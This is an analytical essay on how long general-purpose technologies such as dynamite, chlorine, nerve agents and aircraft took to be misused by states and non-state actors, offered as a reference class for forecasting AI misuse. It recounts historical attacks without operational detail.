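# How general-purpose technologies came to be used for harm, and what that history says about AI misuse

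## What a base rate for misuse would measure

Most widely useful technologies have also been used to do deliberate harm. The chemical industry that made dyes and bleach also made war gases. Aircraft carried mail and then bombs, and criminals use the same encryption that protects bank transfers. People who try to forecast the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) often look to this history to learn how long it took before someone used a new technology to do harm, and who did so first.

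The time between a technology's invention or discovery and its use for harm appears to vary widely. The Italian lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four hand grenades from an aeroplane over Libya on November 1, 1911, just short of eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight (Hancock 2025, *Today In Aviation History*). German troops released chlorine as a war gas near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, 141 years after Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1774. Part of the difference arises because the aeroplane count starts with a working machine, while the chlorine count starts with a laboratory discovery, long before anyone could make the gas by the ton. A fairer comparison would start both counts at the same stage of development, but it isn't obvious which stage that should be.

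### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is how often, or how soon, an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. A *lag* is the number of years from a stated starting date to a stated harmful event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people first misused four technologies 5, 10, 30 and 60 years after an inventor showed that they worked, and that nobody has yet misused a fifth, which is 12 years old. Misuse came within ten years for two of the five, so the base rate for misuse within ten years is 40 percent. The rate for misuse within thirty years could be either three in five or four in five, because the fifth technology still has eighteen years to run. Statisticians call the fifth technology a *censored case*, meaning that the event has not happened by the time of counting, so they know only a minimum lag. The median lag for all five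 technologies is therefore above 12 years and no higher than 30. Dropping the censored case would give a median of 20 years, and entering its lag as 12 would give a median of 12, so neither method is safe.

Suppose armies had wanted the two quickly misused technologies from the start, but have no interest in the technology the forecaster is assessing. If the forecaster drops those two from the reference class, the ten-year base rate falls from two in five to zero in three, even though the history is the same.

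The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1876), in a passage that the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven more years, then John Smith, aged fifty, seems to have an 80 percent chance of reaching sixty-one. But Smith may also be an Englishman and have tuberculosis, and men in those groups die at different rates. Each of his properties puts him in another class. The members of a narrower class resemble him more closely, but there are fewer of them to count. This is tolerable for fifty-year-old men because there are thousands of them. There are only a handful of world-changing technologies, so narrowing the class soon leaves it with one member.

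### Which technologies belong in the class

Economics is the natural place to look for a class, because it has the concept of a *general-purpose technology*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 paper on "engines of growth". *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies it to military affairs and sets out three criteria. The technology must have great potential for continual improvement. It must be pervasive, meaning that many industries use it and that they use it for many different things. Screws are not pervasive in this sense, because nearly every industry uses them but only for fastening. The technology must also have strong complementarities with other technologies, so that it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large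 gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the plant around that arrangement.

Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the criteria. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six characteristics rather than three. One is the lack of close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tip pen. They accept that general-purpose technologies differ from others only by degree. Their narrower definition requires a technology to have many uses. The broader one, which they prefer, also allows a single generic use, such as transport, if most of the economy relies on the technology.

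Whether the aeroplane counts as a general-purpose technology depends on that choice. Bekar and his co-authors include it under their broader definition, along with the railway and the printing press. Ding and Dafoe call it a "near-GPT" and leave it out because aircraft engines have a limited range of applications. They also cite a survey of published lists of general-purpose technologies, none of which included aircraft.

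Industrial chemistry has a stronger claim to be a general-purpose technology. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists chemical engineering alongside steam engines, electricity and the Internet. Poison gas does not qualify, because it is a weapon made with industrial chemistry. Bekar and colleagues list biotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology. In *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, Feldman and Yoon (2012) call recombinant DNA, a biotechnology technique that joins DNA fragments from different sources, a credible candidate. They compared patents linked to the original recombinant DNA patents with a control group of similar origin, and concluded that patent data may be able to reveal the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. This is modest support for classifying recombinant DNA as a general-purpose technology, and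 recombinant DNA is only a small part of biotechnology.

The evidence for AI is recent and mainly covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI meets all three criteria. Improvement is the easiest to show, since the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Estimates of how far AI has spread vary widely with the firms surveyed. In March 2026 about 17 percent of US firms in a representative Census Bureau survey used AI. A few months earlier, the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88 percent, but its sample leans heavily toward large corporations. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes, with similar caution, that generative AI has "considerable potential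 to qualify".

Radio and cryptography are harder to classify. Ding and Dafoe treat wireless telegraphy as one of the military applications of electricity, which would make radio a branch of a general-purpose technology and perhaps not one in its own right. Cryptography fits poorly because it does one kind of job, keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, and for most of its history few people outside armies and embassies had much need of it. Since the growth of online commerce, one could include cryptography under the broader definition, but only by stretching that definition.

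Applied strictly, then, the economists' criteria leave industrial chemistry, biotechnology and AI. Since AI's future is the one in question, the reference class would have only two members. The comparison therefore rests on a looser class of technologies that are broadly useful and *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both benefit and harm. (Ding and Dafoe use "dual-use" more narrowly, for technology with both commercial and military applications. In their sense every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are too limited to be general-purpose.) The looser class includes more cases, but they resemble AI less, which is the trade-off Venn described.

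Dual-use technologies also differ in how much work it takes to convert them from one purpose to the other. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks, are unusually easy to convert. For example, a language model built for customer support could analyse intelligence for an army. Hickey is concerned with how states judge each other's intentions, but easy conversion also means that misuse can follow quickly and that outsiders may have trouble noticing when it began.

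The six cases are industrial chemistry, aircraft, radio, cryptography, biotechnology and AI. Each has major peaceful uses and a documented history of harm, and together they cover harm by blast, poison, disease, propaganda and theft. The list leaves out many technologies that meet the economists' criteria, including the steam engine, the printing press and the laser. Because it includes only technologies with notorious misuses, it is bound to make misuse look more certain than it was.

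Nuclear weapons are missing for a different reason. The United States built the atomic bomb as a state weapons project and nuclear power stations came afterwards, so there was no civilian technology for anyone to turn to harm, and no lag to measure. But leaving the bomb out loses a long censored case, since no group or individual outside a government has set one off in more than eighty years. Cryptography fits the same rule poorly, because governments used ciphers for centuries before the public did. It is still a usable case because strong encryption came into civilian hands from the 1970s on.

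### Misuse, and by whom

*Misuse* here means the deliberate use of a technology to harm people, and *weaponization* means misuse as a means of attack. The definition excludes accidents and pollution but includes acts of war, lawful or not, so Gavotti's grenades count even though he was an officer fighting his country's war. Many readers will find that an odd use of the word. Excluding ordinary warfare would remove most of what states did and usually lengthen the lags.

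To make that possible, the record has to distinguish three kinds of actor: states, organized groups such as terrorist organizations and criminal gangs, and lone individuals. A *non-state actor* is a group or individual not acting for a government, so a hacker paid by a government counts as part of the state. This rule is often hard to apply because governments seldom admit to such arrangements.

The separation matters because these actors differ widely in their access to practical skill. Much of the skill needed to make a technology work is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A state can hire chemists or engineers who already have it, while a lone individual working from a textbook may fail at a step the textbook's author thought too obvious to explain. So how quickly an army adopts a technology is weak evidence of how quickly a gang or a loner will.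 Much of the worry about AI concerns *uplift*, the ability a tool adds to what someone could do without it. An AI system that could stand in for some of the missing skill would give the most uplift to the people with the least skill.

### Four dates

To measure how long a technology takes to be misused, we have to choose a starting date and a harmful event. Two choices for each cover most of what people mean by "time until misuse."

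| Date | Definition | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | The year someone first showed that the technology worked | Which device or experiment counts as the technology |
| Availability date | The year people without state backing could buy or use it | How much money and skill an ordinary buyer may need |
| First harmful use | The first documented misuse, with separate entries for states and for non-state actors | Whether small, failed or disputed attempts count |
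| Mass harm | The first attack or campaign to cause at least 100 deaths or one billion dollars of loss | Where one campaign ends and the next begins |

Bekar and colleagues point out that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge that rarely has a definite starting date, so any date a researcher picks "must be somewhat arbitrary". The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology sometime between 1950 and 1990, but the exact year is debatable. For electricity, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar put most weight on the practical dynamo of 1867 in their earlier book, while the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894. The choice between these two dates alone changes the measured lag before any harmful use by 27 years, more than three times the whole lag between the Wrights and Gavotti.

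The demonstration date is a suitable starting point for questions about states, which can fund a technology while it is still crude and expensive. For groups and individuals, the availability date is usually fairer, because they cannot misuse a technology before they can get it, and the years before it goes on sale provide little evidence of how the public will behave afterward.

A technology's first harmful use can also come long before it causes mass harm. The four grenades dropped over Libya were a first harmful use, but they did not cause mass harm. Ding and Dafoe argue that the full military effects of a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive, because armies depend on civilian industry and skills to exploit it. Their example is Russia, whose forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not take full advantage of electrification. The country did not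 reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per head until 1930. An early first use is therefore poor evidence that mass harm will also come early. The threshold for mass harm is crude, since an attack that kills 99 people falls below it, but the alternative measure in dollars at least includes extortion and sabotage that ruin people without killing them.

The recorded date of first harmful use tends to be too late, because secret programmes and quiet failures often leave no documents. Unless the report is false, the true first misuse came no later than the recorded one, so the recorded lag before first misuse is the longest the true lag could have been.

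Even for well-documented events, the lag can change by decades depending on which one counts as first. The course chapter *The History of Chemical Warfare* dates modern chemical warfare from the chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. Chlorine already had industrial uses by then, according to a reference article from EBSCO, a library database company. But if the question is about toxic gases in general, there are earlier events to choose from. French police used small amounts of tear gas in 1912, according to History.com's *Germans introduce poison gas* (2010). *Ypres, 22 avril 1915*, on the French government's history site Chemins de mémoire, traces the use of toxic gases back to 1845, when General Pélissier used them against the Ouled Riah, a Kabyle tribe. Counted from Scheele's discovery of chlorine in 1774, the lag is 141 years to Ypres, 138 to the police's use of tear gas and 71 to Pélissier's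 attack.

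## Explosives and poison gas from industrial chemistry

By the end of the nineteenth century, European chemical plants were making both high explosives and chlorine for industrial customers. Criminals and revolutionaries began using the explosives within about a decade of their invention. Chemists had known about chlorine for much longer, but nobody used it to kill on a large scale until an army released it by the ton in 1915. Another 75 years passed before a group outside any government tried the same. Both products were cheap and legal, so open sale alone can't explain why people misused explosives so much sooner.

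### Dynamite

Until the 1860s, miners and soldiers relied on black powder. Nitroglycerine was much stronger but dangerous to handle, and explosions destroyed the first American factory that made it after three years. In 1867 the Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, which contained nitroglycerine in a form that workers could move and store far more safely. Mining became its main market. Within ten years Nobel had a share in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries, according to *Alfred Nobel’s dynamite companies*, by the economic historian Lundström. No patent protected dynamite in Germany for most of the 1870s, and eight other companies came to make it there. Prices fell in Britain as German manufacturers competed with Nobel's British company.

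Both sides used dynamite in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, three years after the patent, as Klein recounts on History.com. The earliest well-documented private killer to use it was Alexander Keith, a Scottish-born Canadian living in Dresden under the name William King Thomas. Keith had run out of money and planned to sink a ship for the insurance on its cargo. On December 11, 1875, his time bomb, which contained a commercial variant of dynamite, went off too early, on the quay at Bremerhaven, where a crowd was seeing off the steamer *Mosel*. Oestmann (2015) reports in *Die Uhrmacherkunst im Dienste des Verbrechens* that the explosion left 59 people dead, 29 missing and about 200 wounded.

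If all the missing died, the toll was 88, just under the threshold of 100 for mass harm. Keith had meant the bomb to explode in the Atlantic, after he left the ship at Southampton. The *Mosel* had 94 passengers booked for America and a crew of 107, so the bomb would probably have killed more than 100 people if the plan had worked. Earlier that year, his bomb on another steamer had crossed the ocean without going off. Oestmann suspects that Keith, though he acted alone, got the idea from agents of the Confederate government, whom he had helped with sabotage plots during the American Civil War.

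Organized groups followed four years later. Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will"), a Russian revolutionary organization founded in June 1879, tried to blow up Tsar Alexander II's train that December. In March 1881 its members threw bombs that killed him and at least three other people, including one of the bombers. The bombs held explosives related to dynamite, although histories often describe the assassination as an early use of dynamite itself.

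In Britain, Irish republicans known as Fenians bombed public buildings, barracks and railway stations between January 1881 and early 1885. *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror* reports that Irish-Americans planned and paid for the campaign. The historian Kenna explains in *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’* that the bombers wanted to frighten the English public until it was glad to let Ireland go. The campaign killed 4 people and injured 86. A single gunpowder attack had done more harm in December 1867, the year Nobel patented dynamite, when Fenians trying to free a prisoner from Clerkenwell prison in London killed 12 people and wounded 120. But dynamite gave the Fenians a bomb small enough for one person to carry into a city, which made a long campaign possible.

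### Whether open technologies reach small groups first

In her book *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin draws on this history to distinguish closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, such as those in nuclear weapons and radar, scientific and military elites control access because the technology is expensive, difficult and secret. In an open one, private individuals can buy the technology and find new uses for it. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin attributes the birth of modern terrorism in Europe to dynamite and the mass-market newspaper.

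Openness is only part of her explanation. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of the book, reproduces her list of what small groups look for in a weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if the weapon has symbolic appeal, suits many situations, works well with other new technologies, and has unexpected uses. Dynamite had nearly all of these qualities. Its stability mattered as much as its price, because an explosive that often killed its carriers would have been of little use to a small group.

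Two armies had used dynamite five years before Keith did, so its history doesn't support the argument that open technologies arm private groups before they arm states. It fits a narrower claim better, that terrorists moved ahead of armies in making small bombs. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) discusses Cronin's book, and one of the reviewers, Boyd Brown, relays her account that soldiers wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite "too shattering and unstable" for that purpose. Terrorists didn't face this problem because they had no artillery to supply.

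Cronin also collected data on 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Hammes takes this as a sign that attacks followed the spread of production. That may be right, but a circle with a 150-mile radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England, and by the 1880s most of industrial Europe was probably that close to a factory. Factories also stood near mines and manufacturing towns, where labour conflicts were worst and radical politics had most of its followers. We therefore can't tell from this figure how much the pattern was due to explosives being available nearby and how much to more people there having a motive to use them.

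Cronin's choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate. In the roundtable, Deborah Avant asks why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Cronin replies that she chose two technologies with an outsized effect on political violence in order to ask why they had it, and never meant to sample lethal technologies at random. She also looked at explosives that failed to catch on with terrorists, including guncotton and gelignite, which is a useful check on her list of qualities. But her two main cases still have the bias of any reference class made up of notorious examples. Randall Law, who admires the book, separately criticizes the "four waves" model of terrorism it borrows, because the model starts with the anarchists and leaves out the Ku Klux Klan and its allies, who ran what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century. Terrorism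 on that scale evidently did not require dynamite.

### Casualties and explosives laws

The anarchists killed far fewer people than their reputation suggests. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculates that they killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside the Russian Empire between 1880 and 1914, using guns and daggers as well as bombs. Keith's one bomb may have killed more than half that many. The worst American attack of the era that Hammes mentions came after the years Jensen counts, when a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people in 1920.

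After the 1905 revolution in Russia, assassins from various political parties murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. One historian estimates that anarchists were responsible for at least half of these killings. It isn't known how many of the victims died from explosives. Dynamite had been on the market for almost forty years by then, so the sudden rise in killing was due more to insurrection and the collapse of central authority than to new chemistry.

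Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways depended on. Britain acted early with the Explosives Act of 1875, which regulated the manufacture and sale of gunpowder and dynamite, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*. The Fenians attacked anyway six years later, perhaps because much of their organization was in the United States. In April 1883, Parliament passed another law against the criminal use of explosives. Germany, Austria and Belgium passed similar laws over the next three years, and Switzerland followed in 1894.

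Scholars disagree about how much the laws achieved. Cronin credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe. Hammes contrasts this with the United States, which did not regulate explosives and where anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Jensen's chronology casts doubt on the claim about Europe. Most of the explosives laws he lists date from the mid-1880s, yet he describes the 1890s and the decade after as far more violent. Even France, where the state had held a monopoly on making explosives, suffered anarchist bombings in the 1890s.

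Where anarchist terrorism declined, Jensen attributes this mainly to social and political change, together with governments' efforts to play down the threat. He thinks careful police intelligence helped and heavy-handed repression made things worse. For Britain, he stresses a trade union movement more than twice the size of Germany's, which gave discontented workers another movement to join. Controls on sale may well have contributed, but so much else changed around the same time that the dates alone can't show how much.

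### Chlorine and the First World War

Chlorine was as open a technology as dynamite. Textile makers bleached cloth with it, and by the late nineteenth century chemical companies produced it in bulk. Anarchists could have obtained it, but they are not known to have used it. Chlorine fails several of Cronin's tests because a useful quantity is bulky and hard to hide, and the gas soon thins out in the open air. Even an army with trained crews had to wait for the right wind, and a shift could blow the gas back over its own trenches (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Poison Gas in World War I*, 2013).

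Diplomats tried to ban poison gas before anyone had a working gas weapon. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, the signatories promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. When Germany first attacked with chlorine, its troops released the gas from cylinders, so German officials could claim they had not violated the declaration's wording. Few people outside Germany accepted this argument, but the episode shows that a ban is weak if it covers only one method of delivery.

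Both sides had begun with tear gas. The French army used so little in the opening weeks of the war that the Germans never noticed. In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian lines, to little effect. Fritz Haber, a chemist who directed a research institute in Berlin, then persuaded the German army to try chlorine, and he went to the front to supervise the gas troops. He was already famous for the process that makes ammonia, and so fertilizer, from the nitrogen in the air. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted a weapon that would add little to the strain on German war industry. Chlorine suited him because the dye and bleach industry already made it in large amounts.

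The German chlorine attack near Ypres on April 22, 1915 opened a gap in the Allied line that the Germans were not prepared to exploit. Estimates of the dead range from under a thousand to about five thousand. Even the lowest estimate is well above the threshold for mass harm, so chlorine caused mass harm the first time it was used to kill in war. With dynamite, by contrast, years of small attacks followed the first use. An army that has decided to use a chemical weapon already has the factories, transport and trained men to use it on a large scale.

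Britain and France responded with gas before the end of the year. By the end of the war, about a third of all artillery munitions contained gas, according to estimates cited by HistoryNet. The usual estimate for the whole war is around 1.3 million gas casualties, including the wounded. The amateur history page *World War II air campaign* puts the deaths at under 100,000, which agrees with the commonly quoted figure of 90,000. That would be roughly one in a hundred of the soldiers who died, so gas was a minor weapon in that war, though it killed far more people than terrorists with dynamite ever did.

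### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but not their production or storage. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War with gas, and most experts expected them to use it, but they hardly did so in Europe.

Many writers credit deterrence. In a broadcast on May 10, 1942, Winston Churchill threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* concludes that practical deterrence kept the weapons in storage and that morality had little to do with it. Churchill's private remarks support this in his own case. He told his chief military assistant that it was absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the previous war.

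The political scientist Legro (2000) gives more weight to practical obstacles. When war began, Germany had not weaponized many of its newest agents. Its early victories with conventional forces then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. He accepts that fear of retaliation influenced the armed forces, but Germany had reasons to neglect gas even without that fear.

Other scholars emphasize revulsion as a reason for restraint. People had long regarded poison as a treacherous way to fight, and after 1918 gas came to symbolize the worst of the war. At least one statistical comparison of twentieth-century states that had chemical weapons found that norms explain their restraint better than deterrence does. But because that result covers many wars, it can't establish how leaders in Berlin or London made their decisions in 1942.

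The use of gas elsewhere favours deterrence as an explanation. Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* recounts that Japan gassed Chinese troops in the 1930s, Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s and Iraq used it in the 1980s. In each case the victims had little or no means of retaliating with gas. But these wars could also be explained by norms, if governments felt bound by the taboo only toward enemies they regarded as equals. Deterrence is least convincing as an explanation for the final months of the war in Europe. War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?* points out that Germany still held back when it was on the verge of destruction. By then, threats of retaliation should have counted for less, although using gas had also become harder because the Allies controlled the air. No single explanation seems to cover the whole war.

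This restraint applied only to the battlefield. The Nazi state used gas, some of it a commercial pesticide, to murder prisoners in extermination camps on an enormous scale. If misuse includes any deliberate harm, the Second World War was therefore the worst period for poison gas.

### Nerve agents

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he found tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents interfere with signals between nerves and muscles and are lethal in far smaller amounts than chlorine. The German military took over the discovery and kept it secret. Related insecticides later went on public sale, but nerve agents never did, so in Cronin's terms an open technology had led to a closed one.

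The first generally accepted battlefield use of a nerve agent came in 1984, when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with tabun. Schrader had discovered tabun 48 years earlier, and Germany had been capable of using it in battle for most of that time. Saddam Hussein's forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons during the 1980s, including several thousand Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, where survivors' symptoms suggested a mixture of mustard gas and nerve agents.

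Ten years after Iraq's first attack, a private organization used another nerve agent, sarin. Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic cult in Japan whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On March 20, 1995 they released it in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Many of those counted as injured had mild symptoms or went to hospital because they feared exposure.

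No terrorist group before Aum Shinrikyo had put comparable resources into chemical weapons. Estimates made after the attacks put its assets at up to a billion dollars and its following in the tens of thousands, most of them in Russia. It recruited university-trained chemists and spent what may have been tens of millions of dollars on a plant meant to make sarin on a military scale. It carried out two sarin attacks, which together killed about twenty people. Keith, who was close to bankruptcy, had killed around four times as many with one barrel of explosives.

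*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the most detailed study of what went wrong. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, compared the cult's chemical work with its biological work, which failed completely. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

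The remark holds for a laboratory batch, and Aum had a chemist who could make one. Producing sarin by the ton requires experienced process engineers, and the cult had to attempt it in secret with devoted followers. The plant leaked and never worked as planned. In March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid, so their chemists made the Tokyo batch in a hurry and it came out impure. The attackers also had only a crude way of spreading it. An earlier plan to spray the agent from remote-controlled helicopters had failed.

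People draw opposite lessons from this. Zanders emphasizes the barriers that terrorist groups face, and the fact that Aum fell so far short despite its wealth is strong evidence for them. Danzig's team saw evidence that chemical weapons are a more realistic option for terrorists than biological ones. One can also read the Tokyo attack as a near miss, because a purer batch in the same trains could have killed many more people. The record probably supports both views. Money and degrees did not get Aum the practical skill it needed, but the gap may not have been very wide by the end.

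### Gas in the hands of later groups

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Non-state groups continued to use chemicals, but mostly older and simpler ones.

In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, used chlorine against a government military camp. Historians generally regard this as the earliest chemical attack by a non-state force in war. It injured dozens of soldiers, and some of the gas drifted back over the attackers, as it had in 1915. In Iraq in 2006 and 2007, insurgents linked to al-Qaeda combined chlorine with vehicle bombs. The chlorine added fear and injuries, but few deaths beyond those caused by the explosions.

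The Islamic State went further, using both chlorine and sulphur mustard, a blistering agent from the First World War, in Iraq and Syria between about 2014 and 2017. At its height, the group operated much like a state, though no country recognized it. It governed millions of people, collected taxes and controlled the university laboratories in Mosul. Even so, none of its chemical attacks came close to killing a hundred people. The Syrian government, fighting in the same war, killed hundreds in one night with sarin near Damascus in August 2013.

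### Dates for the three technologies

Some of the dates are judgment calls. Chlorine became available in bulk in the late nineteenth century, but not in any single year, so the table uses 1890. The first documented harmful use of dynamite by a lone individual was the Bremerhaven bomb of 1875, and the first by an organized group was the railway attack of 1879. Terrorists with dynamite caused mass harm in this period only if the Russian killings of 1906 and 1907 count as one campaign and enough of them involved explosives. Lags start at the demonstration date unless the table gives another starting point.

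| | Dynamite | Chlorine | Nerve agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 1867 | 1774 | 1936 |
| Availability date | About 1868 | About 1890 | Never on open sale |
| First harmful use by a state | 1870–71 (3 years) | 1915 (141 years; about 25 from availability) | 1984 (48 years) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | 1875, lone individual (8 years); 1879, organized group (12 years) | 1990 (216 years; about 100 from availability) | 1994 (58 years) |
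| First mass harm by a state | No clear date | 1915 (141 years) | By 1988 (52 years) |
| First mass harm by a non-state actor | Possibly 1906–07 (39 years) | None by December 2026 (at least 252 years; about 136 from availability) | None by December 2026 (at least 90 years) |

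## Aircraft, from military bombing to small drones

Armies adopted the aeroplane far more quickly than chlorine gas. Private attackers had access to aeroplanes almost as early but did little damage from the air for decades. The worst attack came in 2001, when men hijacked airliners. After 2013, cheap drones gave hundreds of armed groups crude air power.

### Bombing by armies

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903. In 1911 Gavotti dropped grenades on an enemy camp and an oasis outside Tripoli. They are usually considered the first bombs dropped from an aeroplane in war, though nobody has shown that they killed anyone. He wrote to his father that boxes of bombs had arrived without instructions. Austrian forces had already sent bombs over Venice on unmanned balloons while besieging the city in 1849. The 1899 Hague conference that banned gas projectiles also banned dropping explosives from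 the air, but only for five years. Germany, France and other large powers did not sign the renewal in 1907.

The bombing of towns far behind the front began in January 1915, when German airships killed four people in Norfolk, England. In June 1916, French aeroplanes bombed the German city of Karlsruhe and killed about 120 people, many of them children at a circus. German air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people during the First World War.

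Those raids were small compared with what people expected next. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that no defence could stop bombers and that explosives, fire and gas dropped on cities would quickly break a nation's will. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". He expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive lasting sixty days would kill 600,000 people and injure twice as many. They assumed about fifty casualties for each ton of bombs, a rate based largely on a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918.

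German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain over nearly six years, a tenth of what the planners had expected in two months. The Luftwaffe could not drop nearly the tonnage that planners had assumed. Radar made the defence much stronger than Baldwin had thought possible, and neither side used gas. Londoners did not panic as officials had feared.

The bombing of Germany and Japan came closer to the forecasts. Estimates of the civilians killed by Allied bombing in Germany range from about 350,000 to 600,000. Several hundred thousand people died in Japan, perhaps 100,000 of them in Tokyo on a single night in March 1945. By then bombers could do to a city roughly what Douhet had imagined, but building enough of them had taken years of war production. Despite the bombing, German arms output kept rising until mid-1944. The forecasters were right that bombing could kill on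 an enormous scale, but they expected it too soon and were wrong about how easily societies would fall apart.

### Early private attacks

Private buyers could order an aeroplane from about 1909, and after the First World War surplus American trainers sold for a few hundred dollars, but criminals and rebels made little use of them. During the Battle of Blair Mountain in West Virginia in 1921, thousands of armed coal miners fought a force led by a county sheriff, Don Chafin. His side hired private planes and dropped homemade bombs on the miners, killing no one as far as historians know. Coal companies paid for much of Chafin's force, but he was a public official, so the bombing hardly counts as a non-state attack. Survivors of the Tulsa race massacre, three months earlier, reported private planes dropping incendiaries on the city's Black district, and historians still disagree about those reports.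 A clearer example of a non-state attack came in 1926, when gangsters in southern Illinois had a pilot bomb a rival bootlegger's roadhouse, to little effect.

These attackers had planes, but a light plane could carry only a small load and its crew had no good way to aim. A bomb in a parked wagon was cheaper and more accurate, so the price of a plane can't have been the main reason private bombing from the air stayed rare.

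On October 10, 1933, a bomb destroyed a United Airlines passenger plane over Indiana and killed all seven people on board, in the first proven sabotage of an airliner in flight. Nobody ever established who planted it. The explosive was the weapon and the aircraft was the target, so the attack belongs at least as much to the history of explosives. But altitude made a small bomb far deadlier than it would have been on the ground, and later attackers exploited that, including those who killed 329 people on an Air India flight in 1985.

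### Hijacking and passenger screening

Hijackers wanted the aircraft itself, usually for transport or as a bargaining chip. Many of those who seized American planes in the 1960s wanted to go to Cuba. Hijacking of American aircraft began in May 1961 and remained rare until 1968. The yearly counts for the wave that followed differ slightly between Zwirner's descriptive study of skyjacking, which has figures up to January 1974, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011).

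| Year | US aircraft (Zwirner) | US aircraft (Bureau of Transportation Statistics) | Foreign aircraft (Bureau of Transportation Statistics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | – | – |
| 1969 | 40 | – | – |
| 1970 | 27 | 25 | 49 |
| 1971 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| 1972 | 31 | 26 | 30 |
| 1973 | – | 2 | 20 |
| 1974 | – | 3 | 17 |
| 1975 | – | 6 | 13 |
| 1976 | – | 2 | 14 |

In 1972 an American traveller could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and airlines checked very few passengers with metal detectors, as Koerner recalls in *The Year of the Skyjacker*. From January 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to screen every passenger and all hand luggage. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from 26 to 2 in a year, while hijackings of foreign aircraft, most of which the rule did not cover, fell by only a third.

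That contrast is good evidence that screening worked, but other things changed too. In February 1973 Cuba, the hijackers' favourite refuge, agreed with the United States to prosecute or return them. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (1977), the economist William Landes tried to separate the causes statistically. He found that hijackings also fell as capture, imprisonment and long sentences became more likely. He still judged screening highly effective, although expensive. It added about $194 million to security costs between 1973 and 1976, or $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. Those figures imply that screening prevented about 21 to 60 hijackings in four years. The range is wide because it is hard to say how long the wave would have lasted without screening.

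Landes counted 19 hijackings outside the United States from 1961 to 1967, 174 from 1968 to 1972 and 56 after that. So hijacking rose and fell abroad too, which suggests that part of the American pattern came from imitation and then a worldwide reaction.

Few of these hijackers killed anyone. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 hijackings and 46 deaths worldwide in the five peak years. Airlines sensibly concluded that crews should cooperate, land the plane and let others negotiate.

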